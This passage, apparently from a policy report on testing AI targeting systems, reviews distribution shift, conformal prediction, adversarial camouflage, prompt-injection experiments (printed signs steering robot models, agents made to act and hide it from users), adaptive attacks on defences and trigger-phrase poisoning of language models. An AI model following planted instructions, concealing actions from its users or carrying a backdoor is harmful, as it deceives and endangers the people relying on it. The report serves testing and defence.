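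The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original sensor, although the story is often retold as a fall from 90% to 25%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account which of them caused the low accuracy. He was more worried about the program's misplaced confidence than about its accuracy, and he blamed the training data.

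Project Maven's record is longer but harder to interpret. A week after its first combat trials began, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Neither source defines its measure, so the figures could both be correct. An algorithm can recognise four out of five real vehicles and still produce more false detections than correct ones.

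Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Detection scores dropped to 10–30%, then recovered after the team collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms.

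York (2024), in *NYT*, cites Bloomberg figures for Maven and human analysts that are close to those in Air Force Times, and specifies that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

Officials and journalists reported these numbers without the test sets or scoring rules, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. The pattern is still persuasive because performance fell in two very different places and rose again when the training data improved. The recovery also took time. Russia invaded in February 2022, and according to Kraus, American staff were frequently passing Maven's finds to Ukraine by May. A weapon that selected its own targets would have needed another way to avoid mistakes in the meantime.

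### Newer models on degraded and infrared pictures

Maven's early algorithms were classifiers. Researchers have since tested vision-language models, which are foundation models that process both images and text, on imagery closer to what a drone or satellite records.

*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 19 models on questions about satellite and aerial images. On multiple-choice questions about images with blur, noise, haze or compression faults, general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered between 36% and 48% correctly. Most of the models adapted to overhead imagery did worse, and they often scored nearly as well without the image, which suggests that they were guessing from the wording. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better. The test also didn't include the same questions with clean images, so it cannot separate the effect of image quality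 from the difficulty of the questions.

A few months later, *SkyNative* (2026) described a specialised model that scored 63% on the same degraded pictures, compared with 24% to 38% for four earlier specialised models. But the improvement did not carry over to another kind of shift. When asked to match an ordinary picture with a radar image of the same place, the model scored only 29%, while GPT-4o had scored 73%.

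Matched comparisons are more informative. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) tested an object detector on overhead images with 12 kinds of corruption. Its average score fell 4.4 points from its score on clean images, to 69.0, the smallest drop among the pretraining methods compared. The drop is modest, but researchers had chosen the corruptions in advance. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) notes that robustness studies differ in their tasks and in how they degrade images, and recommends keeping the labels and categories identical across clean and corrupted images.

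Infrared pictures are a larger change because they record heat instead of colour. *RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, 2025) asked 19 models more than 1,600 yes-or-no questions about pairs of ordinary and thermal pictures, and even the strongest models struggled. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on about 55,000 questions. Most models could tell a raw thermal picture from an ordinary one, but performance fell when the researchers displayed the same heat data in different colours. When asked for a person's temperature, models often gave a textbook value such as 36.8°C instead of reading the picture. Further training brought one model close to human performance on several tasks, but the researchers still considered such models too unreliable for real thermal applications.

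Reading temperatures is a different task from recognising trucks, and some results point the other way. In *Thermo-VL* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-VL answered 86% of questions correctly from infrared pictures and 83% from ordinary ones, but only 76% when it received both. On Moshtaghi's benchmark, the study's baseline model scored 77% with ordinary pictures and 61% with thermal pictures added. Special training raised the 61% to 69%. A programme that adds a heat camera to its drone therefore has to test the new combination, because it cannot assume that accuracy will rise or fall.

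None of these studies used pictures from a war or asked a model to choose a target. They support the claim that a model's accuracy on clear daylight pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on other imagery, but do not give an error rate for any weapon.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to decide

Engineers can try to build systems that detect unfamiliar conditions, which is called out-of-distribution detection. In one common method, the network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the system measures how far that list is from the lists for the training pictures. Engineers choose a cut-off distance, perhaps one that 5% of familiar pictures exceed, and the system flags anything farther away.

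This gives them some control over false alarms, as long as familiar pictures still look as they did. It doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar pictures. A detector that flags 95% of smoky pictures in a test may miss most snowy ones, and testers can measure its performance only on the conditions they thought to include.

A change in proportions does not make any individual picture unusual, although software could detect over several hours that the mix of traffic has changed. A change in meaning may not be visible in the pictures at all, since an ambulance full of rifles looks like any other ambulance, so detecting it requires other information. After the Minab strike, some targeting experts hoped that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, according to The Decoder.

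A system can decline to decide on pictures it has flagged, which researchers call abstention. If the model in the smoke example declined every smoky picture, it would be 99% accurate on the rest, but it would decide only 40% of cases in the battle, compared with 90% in the test. A weapon could meet a strict error limit this way and still be of little use in the battle.

If the system passes the declined cases to a person, that person's workload rises as conditions get worse. Suppose ten drones each see 30 trucks an hour and one operator handles every case they decline. At 10% smoke the operator has two minutes for each declined truck, and at 60% smoke only 20 seconds. Testers would have to measure how well operators judge under the heavier workload.

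Many abstention rules decline the answers in which the model is least confident, and this often reduces errors in familiar conditions. But in Simpson's example, a rule that declined answers with less than 80% confidence might have accepted most of the wrong ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, offers a mathematical guarantee and works with any model. The system outputs a list of labels instead of just one, and the list is longer when the picture is harder to classify.

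Suppose developers keep 999 labelled pictures out of training. They score each picture as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label, so a high score means a bad mistake. They take the 950th smallest score as the cut-off. In general, with n pictures and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

For a new picture, the software lists every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, it lists any label with a probability of at least 10%. If the model assigns a truck a 75% probability of being military, 20% of being a farm truck and 5% of being an ambulance, the list is "military, farm". A weapon designed to be cautious would fire only if "military" were the only label listed.

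The guarantee is:

P(the list contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds because the new picture's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among the scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the first 950. This requires the old and new pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Pictures from a peacetime range are not exchangeable with pictures from a smokier battle.

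Suppose the list contains the correct label for 97% of clear pictures and 77% of smoky ones. The average is the promised 95% when 10% of the pictures are smoky, but it falls to 85% when 60% are, and nothing in the output reveals the change. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) how to restore the guarantee by weighting the scores, but their method requires the same knowledge as reweighting a test does, and it fails in the same way for conditions that nobody sampled.

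Even without any shift, the 95% is an average over all pictures, so the error rate can be higher among those on which the weapon fires. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 50 lists may omit the correct label. If the weapon fires only on the 200 pictures whose lists contain "military" alone, and all 50 mistakes are among them, a quarter of the strikes are wrong.

Developers could instead calibrate the cut-off on non-targets alone, which would directly limit the false engagement rate. To limit that rate to one in 20,000, they would need at least 19,999 non-targets that are exchangeable with those in the field, and a separate set for each protected group. Conformal prediction is a good way to use representative data, but developers would still have to collect that data.

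### Broad training and the operational domain

Supporters of foundation models have good reason to expect them to cope better with shift than older classifiers did. A model trained on pictures of trucks in snow, in films, in drawings and from the air will find fewer kinds of picture unfamiliar. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2021 with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and a conventional classifier both recognised 76% of objects in a standard set of photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP recognised 60% and the classifier 25%. Alex Fang and colleagues later traced most of this advantage to the diversity of the training pictures.

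CLIP, however, read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a very simple statistical model. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar pictures in its training data, which they could check because they had assembled it. A military customer that buys a commercial model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it may discover a gap only when the model fails because of it.

A foundation model may also adapt to a change in meaning faster than a classifier. Operators could write in its prompt that an armed group has begun to use ambulances, whereas Maven's suppliers had to collect pictures and retrain their models. But if the report is wrong or too general, that sentence could expose every ambulance in the area to attack, and testers would have approved the model before the sentence was added.

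Not knowing what a model was trained on also makes it hard to keep test images independent of the training data, which is why Fu and colleagues included previously unpublished satellite images. Out-of-distribution detection is also harder, because engineers can't measure an input's distance from training examples they don't have. They would have to define "familiar" using their own reference set.

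The most defensible approach is to limit the declared operational domain to conditions testers have sampled, even if the developer's data covered more. If the tests included snow, smoke and one model of heat camera, the domain includes only the combinations of these that were tested, and the weapon needs a person's approval in any other conditions. Broad training may help the model pass more of these tests, but it does not count as evidence that the model is reliable in untested conditions. After the weapon is fielded, monitoring can show whether conditions have moved outside the domain.

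Such a declaration is much easier to write for the sea than for a city, where the inputs and their meaning vary from one street to the next. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes an argument she heard for accepting weaker algorithms at sea. The argument is that once civilian vessels have had time to leave an area, everything still there is essentially hostile, so the software needs only to detect that something is there, not identify which ship it is. This makes the weapon less sensitive to haze or an unfamiliar hull. But every strike then depends on the assumption that civilians have left. If a fishing boat with a broken engine has stayed behind, the software will detect it correctly and attack it.

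## Adversarial conditions: when an opponent chooses the inputs

In war, some changes in a model's inputs are deliberate. An adaptive adversary studies a system and changes its own behaviour to make the system fail. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against such adversaries. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor predictor of how often they can make the system fail.

Suppose the model on the drone that watches for ammunition trucks labels any truck with a certain striped tarpaulin as a farm truck. Only one truck in a million has such a tarpaulin. A test with 30,000 trucks has a 3% chance of including one, and a single miss would hardly change the score. If the enemy unit then discovers this weakness and buys these tarpaulins for its whole fleet, the drone will miss every ammunition truck, although the model has not changed and the one-in-a-million figure was correct.

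Testers therefore need a second figure alongside the average:

average failure rate = share of natural cases on which the model fails

worst-case failure rate = share of natural cases for which at least one change in A makes the model fail

Here A is the set of changes the opponent has the means to make. If A contains 50 paint schemes, and each causes the model to err on a random 1% of trucks, a scheme picked at random works 1% of the time. An opponent who can try all 50 on each truck and keep one that works will succeed with about 40% of trucks. The result depends on A as much as on the model, so testers have to state what they assumed the opponent could alter, know and spend.

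An enemy must also spend money or equipment to find a weakness. An enemy who could experiment only on the live weapon would lose a truck in most failed attempts. If the weapon uses a commercial foundation model, the enemy can experiment on that model without risking any trucks. At a tenth of a cent per picture, a million trials would cost $1,000, and a guided search would need far fewer.

### Camouflage, decoys and altered objects

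In June 2026, Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reported that Russia was painting military vehicles in vivid stripes that could hide them from Ukraine's AI-assisted drones. According to TWZ, Russia had earlier laid tyres on its aircraft to confuse weapons that find targets by matching them to a stored image. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin confirmed that such paint can work, but expected any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life". Ukraine would retrain its classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, Russia would change the stripes, and the cycle would start again. Repainting a truck probably costs less than retraining the classifier.

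Decoys are designed to draw fire. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed foam or wooden drones into its attacks, each with a lens that makes it look like an armed drone on radar. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, and puts their price below $10,000 each. If a defender fires a $500,000 missile at each of 50 decoys, it spends $25 million to destroy less than $500,000 worth of drones. Using Ukraine's $2,500 interceptor drones instead would cost $125,000. Maurin founded a company that makes decoys, and he presents their effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

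Miller (2026) reports in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* that Russia has also placed mannequins in trenches. A drone that attacks a mannequin in an empty trench wastes a munition, but if the mannequin stands beside an occupied house, the same error can kill the people inside.

Laboratory studies have measured how well camouflage fools detectors, mostly at small scale. Researchers use a computer to search for a surface pattern that lowers a detector's confidence, then print and photograph it. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested an 18-centimetre model car in front of projected scenes. The detector missed the car in every picture, but there were too few pictures to calculate the usual accuracy score. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1,440 views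 of a simulated car, taken from eight heights and every two degrees around it, but its physical tests used 1:24 scale models. Neither set-up reproduces mud, haze or a camera three kilometres away.

Tests on people are closer to field conditions. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothing patterns and found that they worked against several person detectors in real surroundings as the viewpoint, pose and light changed. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns restricted to a fixed palette, which look more like the camouflage armies already use. The paper presents them as a tool for testing detectors and explicitly does not claim that they would hide anyone in practice.

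### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Unlike older image classifiers, a model that can read may treat text in its input as an instruction. An opponent can exploit this by planting such text, an attack called prompt injection.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with printed signs and a small robot car that took its commands from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, the model wrongly commanded the car to proceed in 4% of tests. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign beside it. GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. For a second model, InternVL, the error rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the vehicle and 42% with one beside it. In related tests on recorded images, the researchers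 attributed GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may resist such signs, but a programme would have to test that.

Patches without words can work too. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a printed patch made a physical robot fail every task the researchers tried, even though they had no access to the inner workings of the model controlling it. The paper describes only three trials with the patch in different positions, so the attack's true success rate could be much lower than 100%.

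*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through text that an agent reads in emails, files and web pages. To succeed, an attacker had to trigger a harmful action and, in nearly all of the 41 scenarios, also keep any sign of it out of the model's final answer. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas. However, they had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

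In one scenario, the agent marked a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and left it out of a summary of the user's inbox. A targeting model could fail in the same way if an opponent planted a document that made it omit a recent report that a building had become a school. The operator would see no sign in the summary that anything was missing.

An attacker who can try repeatedly succeeds much more often than these per-attempt rates suggest. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Claude Fable 5.1 from a safety report Anthropic published in September 2026.

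| Model and setting | Success at the first attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, mixed tasks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had no successes in one setting and a 79% success rate in another, so a weapons programme cannot rely on results from office software.

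### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The low figures for Fable 5.1 come from 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had selected in advance. Anthropic also reported results against Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attacks as it goes. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. Shade succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and in 18 when software screened the incoming text for injections. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the deployment in advance and risk being detected each time they retry.

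The two tests also rank the models differently. After 15 attempts, the selected attacks had succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against the older Opus 5, but Shade broke Opus 5 in only 27 scenarios. The results are not strictly comparable because the first test covers more than coding, but a buyer who looked only at the selected attacks might have chosen the model that an adaptive attacker could break more easily. Shade's success also means that keeping a military version of a model secret offers limited protection, since an opponent can practise on related models.

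Published defences have done even worse against attackers who know how they work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences mark the trusted instructions or repeat them after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

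Defenses have also improved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, this would put the failure rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but only if opponents picked their scenarios at random. The same article reports a 2.0% success rate for Gray Swan's selected attacks on Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, when Anthropic had added 670 newer attacks to its comparison, the rate was 4.8%. Changes to the safeguards may explain part of the increase, but scores against known attacks tend to go out of date.

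### Poisoned training data

An opponent can also tamper with a model before the military has chosen it, because developers train on text from the public web, where anyone can plant documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to measure how many planted documents it takes to poison one. Each planted document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever it encountered the phrase.

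The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for that model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests only if the trigger was present.

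Making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it call a school a barracks, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. But the models behaved normally without the trigger, which is worrying for testers, and those in the related experiments did so even when given a similar phrase. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and random testing has almost no chance of finding the right one.

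Protection against poisoning therefore has to come mostly from records of where the training data came from and who could alter it. A military can keep such records for the training data it adds, but it depends on the developer for records of the original data. It should check its own data closely, because 250 altered pictures in a set of 100,000 would be easy to overlook.

### Making civilians look like targets

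Most research on camouflage measures how well it hides a vehicle or person. An opponent may instead want a weapon to attack civilians, because the attack would use up munitions, draw fire away from soldiers or turn opinion against the force that fired.

Burbano and colleagues measured a harmless version of this. They used CloudTrack, a drone tracking system in which a language model picks the vehicle that matches a written description, and set it to look for a particular police force's car. When they digitally added lettering with the force's name to civilian cars, GPT-4o accepted the wrong car in 92% of the pictures they had used to design the lettering and in 91% of new ones. It never accepted the wrong car without the lettering.

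Such an attack can make a system unreliable even if it passed every ordinary test. The earlier system with 99% precision nominated about 47.5 real targets and 0.5 non-targets. If an opponent alters 50 civilian vehicles and the alteration works nine times in ten, the system nominates another 45 non-targets and its precision falls to 51%.

Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, so they do not excuse the resulting strikes. Testers should therefore let a mock enemy alter farm trucks, ambulances and the belongings of role players, and count the wrongful engagements that result.

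### What a formal certificate covers

A failed search for attacks cannot prove that none exists. A formal certificate can, within strict limits. In one method, randomised smoothing, software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and has the classifier vote on the label. A small change to the picture can shift only a limited share of the votes, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a share p of the votes, the label stays the same for every change smaller than:

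R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. When σ is 0.25 and the vote share is 97.7%, R is 0.5. Each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in those values.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They certified the correct label against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of photographs in a standard test. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% in 2022. But turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, more than three times the limit. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels moves each colour value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

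Other certificates cover larger changes confined to one part of the picture. In 2022 Chong Xiang and colleagues guaranteed the right label for 62% of photographs against any square patch covering 2% of the picture. Stripes on a truck that fills a tenth of the picture are well outside that guarantee. Burbano and colleagues suggest that similar methods might work against misleading signs, but leave this to future research.

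Certifying a model against false intelligence is even harder, because there is no useful way to measure the size of a lie. Replacing "school" with "barracks" changes only one word, but it makes a civilian building look like a military target. Certificates are worth having against sensor noise and slight digital tampering, but they would contribute little to a case for delegating attacks in a city.

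### How to report red-team results

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Each success proves that a weakness exists, so the best result any team achieves is a lower bound on how vulnerable the system is. A more skilled or patient opponent may do better. Officials can interpret the result only if the report includes the following:

- **What the attackers knew.** Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who can see its scores and those who see only its answers. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may obtain the weights, so at least one team should have them.
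- **How much effort they spent.** This means people, hours, attempts, computing and materials.
- **How often they succeeded.** The report should give the share of attempts and the share of scenarios, with and without safeguards, and separate wrongful engagements from missed targets.
- **What happened after a fix.** The team should search again from scratch instead of repeating attacks that the developers have already seen.

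For the truck drone, a report might state that six people with a copy of the weights spent 400 hours, plus $20,000 on paint and tarpaulins, and got the drone to nominate a farm truck as a target in 12 of 40 scenarios. The time to the first success after each repair would be especially useful. If it rises from 40 hours to 300 and then 900, the repairs are making attacks harder, but if it stays at 40, engineers are only fixing the attacks already found. Even 900 hours is about a week's work for a team of 20, so officials need to compare the figure with the hours an enemy could devote to an attack. Anthropic's report gives attempts, scenarios and results with and without safeguards, so it is a reasonable starting point.

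### Deceiving people and combining sensors

Supporters of delegation can reply that people and older sensors are deceived too. The American MALD decoy makes enemy radar track aircraft that do not exist, according to *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* (Griessel, 2026). *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (Nieberg, 2026) reported in November that drones shaped like birds went undetected at a US Air Force exercise. Maurin recalls that one night in January 2025, he pretended over the radio from a Ukrainian command post to be calling for help from a trench. Within two minutes, two Russian soldiers came out to check the trench, in full view of a Ukrainian drone.

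The reply is fair, and testers should try the same deceptions on human crews. But an enemy can rarely rehearse against one crew thousands of times, and crews differ more than copies of a model do. People and models also make different mistakes. Vivid stripes that confuse a classifier make a truck easier for a person to notice, so an operator who watches the original video might catch errors that wouldn't be visible in the model's summary.

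Different sensors can help for the same reason. United24 Media, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, notes that paint does not affect thermal cameras. The protection a second sensor gives depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose an opponent alters a civilian truck so that it looks military to the ordinary camera 90% of the time and to the thermal camera 10% of the time. A weapon that fires only when the truck looks military to both cameras will attack it at most 10% of the time, while one that fires when it looks military to either will attack it at least 90% of the time. The stricter rule also makes it easier for an enemy truck to escape attack, because it has to evade only one of the two cameras.

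The advantage of using two sensors shrinks if one countermeasure fools both, such as a decoy with a heater inside. It may also shrink if both sensors feed the same foundation model. GPT-4o recognised the obstacle in front of the robot car and still followed the sign, and a model could discount a thermal picture in the same way. Separate software should therefore judge each sensor's data, and a simple program should compare the results. Testers would still have to measure the benefit with a red team that knows about both sensors.

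At sea, a convincing decoy has to imitate the speed, shape and heat of an attacking drone, and shooting it down uses up a missile. In a city, an opponent could pay a farmer to carry vegetables on his truck in real ammunition crates. Every sensor would detect the crates correctly, but the weapon would still attack a civilian.

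## What current evaluations of foundation models show

Developers and outside researchers regularly test leading foundation models, but seldom to decide whether a model may choose targets. Their results are still the best public guide to how close these models come to the accuracy, consistency and resistance to deception that a weapon would need.

### What each kind of test measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and its main result is usually the share that a model gets right. This makes models easy to compare, but the score depends heavily on which questions the designers chose. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 did best with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. By November the best models were scoring 96% to 98%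 on a different set of questions that people find easy. Newer models and the choice of questions may each explain part of the difference. Neither score predicts how often the drone watching the road would recognise a farm truck.

An agent test gives a model a computer and a job, such as repairing a program, then checks the result. This is closer to the work of a model that handles several steps of a targeting decision, because in both an early mistake can spoil the later steps. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models attempted about 100 programming tasks five times each. Only 26 of the 699 model-task pairs earned full credit on every run. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, and each was ahead on some of them. A programme that chose between them by overall rank could therefore pick the worse one for its task.

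Pre-release testing combines both methods with red-teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, attack computer systems or automate AI research.

Many of these tests look for a dangerous ability, so a single success can be an important warning. A commander who delegates lethal decisions needs a different kind of test, one that shows failures are rare. For example, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but had too few hard tasks to find one. During this capability test, METR incidentally saw the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, make poor choices about which information to prioritise. Such errors would matter far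 more in a model that had to choose between an old record of a naval base and a newer note about a school.

Pre-release testers also have limited independence. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2 and that Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. A government that relied on such a summary would want its own testers to repeat the tests.

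### Average accuracy and consistency

Suppose the model on the truck drone makes the right decision 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it makes 20 correct decisions in a row is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The model makes at least one mistake in about one patrol in three. To have a 99% chance of getting all 20 decisions in a patrol right, it would need to be right 99.95% of the time, or wrong about once in 2,000 decisions.

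The calculation can be too pessimistic because errors are rarely independent. *ArgGYM* (2026) tested models on logic problems with several linked claims to judge. In 45 of the 47 comparisons where a model solved at least one problem completely, it solved more of them than expected if its errors were independent, in one case 12.5 times as many. But clustering only means that fewer patrols contain errors, and the total number of errors stays the same.

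Researchers use two measures to separate what a model can do from what it does every time. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its k attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success every time (passᵏ) = pᵏ

If a model succeeds on 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 24% chance of succeeding in all four. The first figure is useful to a mathematician who can check several proofs and keep a correct one, but only the second is relevant to a weapon, because nobody can undo a wrong strike.

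*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they found a right answer at least once in every family. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra.

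Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason reduced these errors much less than it reduced errors with text and symbols. This is a concern for targeting, where many errors start with a misread image, because it suggests that reasoning longer about an image does not make up for perceiving it poorly.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. But nobody designed the pictures to deceive, as an enemy would. The exam is also too small to support a strong claim of reliability. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on all 136 families would be compatible with failure on about 2% of similar families.

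Rewording a question can have as much effect as changing the picture. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of each question. On a set of school mathematics problems, the median model answered 93.8% correctly in the original wording but only 77.8% correctly in every wording. This is another reason to keep a weapon's prompt fixed once the weapon is approved.

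Using several models does not necessarily help, because they can all fail on the same questions. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models had three tries at each of 2,876 visual questions. On 16% of the questions, every model failed all three times, so a vote among the eight would have failed too. The share of questions that no model solved was 62% for counting and 37% for reading text in pictures. Counting matters for proportionality, since a system that cannot count the people around a truck cannot estimate how many of them a strike would kill. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but another model beat it at perceiving colours.

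### Calibration, severity and the reliability of agents

Several studies in 2026 tried to replace the single accuracy score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposed measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately. It tested 14 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. All 14 predate the leading models of late 2026.

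Its consistency score for a task on which a model succeeds in a share p of runs is:

(2p − 1)²

A model that succeeds half the time scores 0 for consistency, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A model that mistakes every ambulance for an ammunition truck would therefore score 1, so the consistency score is useful only alongside accuracy. The robustness score is the model's accuracy when something goes wrong, such as a software tool breaking, divided by its normal accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the score is 0.8.

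Predictability concerns the model's confidence in its own answers. Besides being calibrated, a model should discriminate, meaning it reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that reports 90% confidence about every truck and is right about 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator decide which trucks to check. A model that reports 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong discriminates perfectly, but a weapon that fires at 95% confidence or higher would act on all the model's mistakes. Testers could correct the second model by raising the firing threshold, if the pattern held in the field, but they could do little to correct the first.

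Safety scores usually count how often a model breaks a listed rule, without measuring how severe each breach is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Accuracy also ignores severity, since it counts a missed enemy truck and an attack on an ambulance as one error each. The paper also recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task instead of only the final result. If testers looked only at strikes, they would miss the error of a drone that selected an ambulance as a target and then lost sight of it.

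*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has two rules that a weapons programme could adopt unchanged. Testers set the minimum result for each measure before the first run, and they never combine the measures into a single score. If a model scored 0.99 on three measures and 0.60 on avoiding forbidden actions, its average of 0.89 would hide the low score. The profile also calls for reports of how many prohibited actions the agent attempted and how many the safeguards blocked. For a weapon, the number of attempts would show how much it relied on the software that enforces its limits on time and area.

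### METR's time horizon

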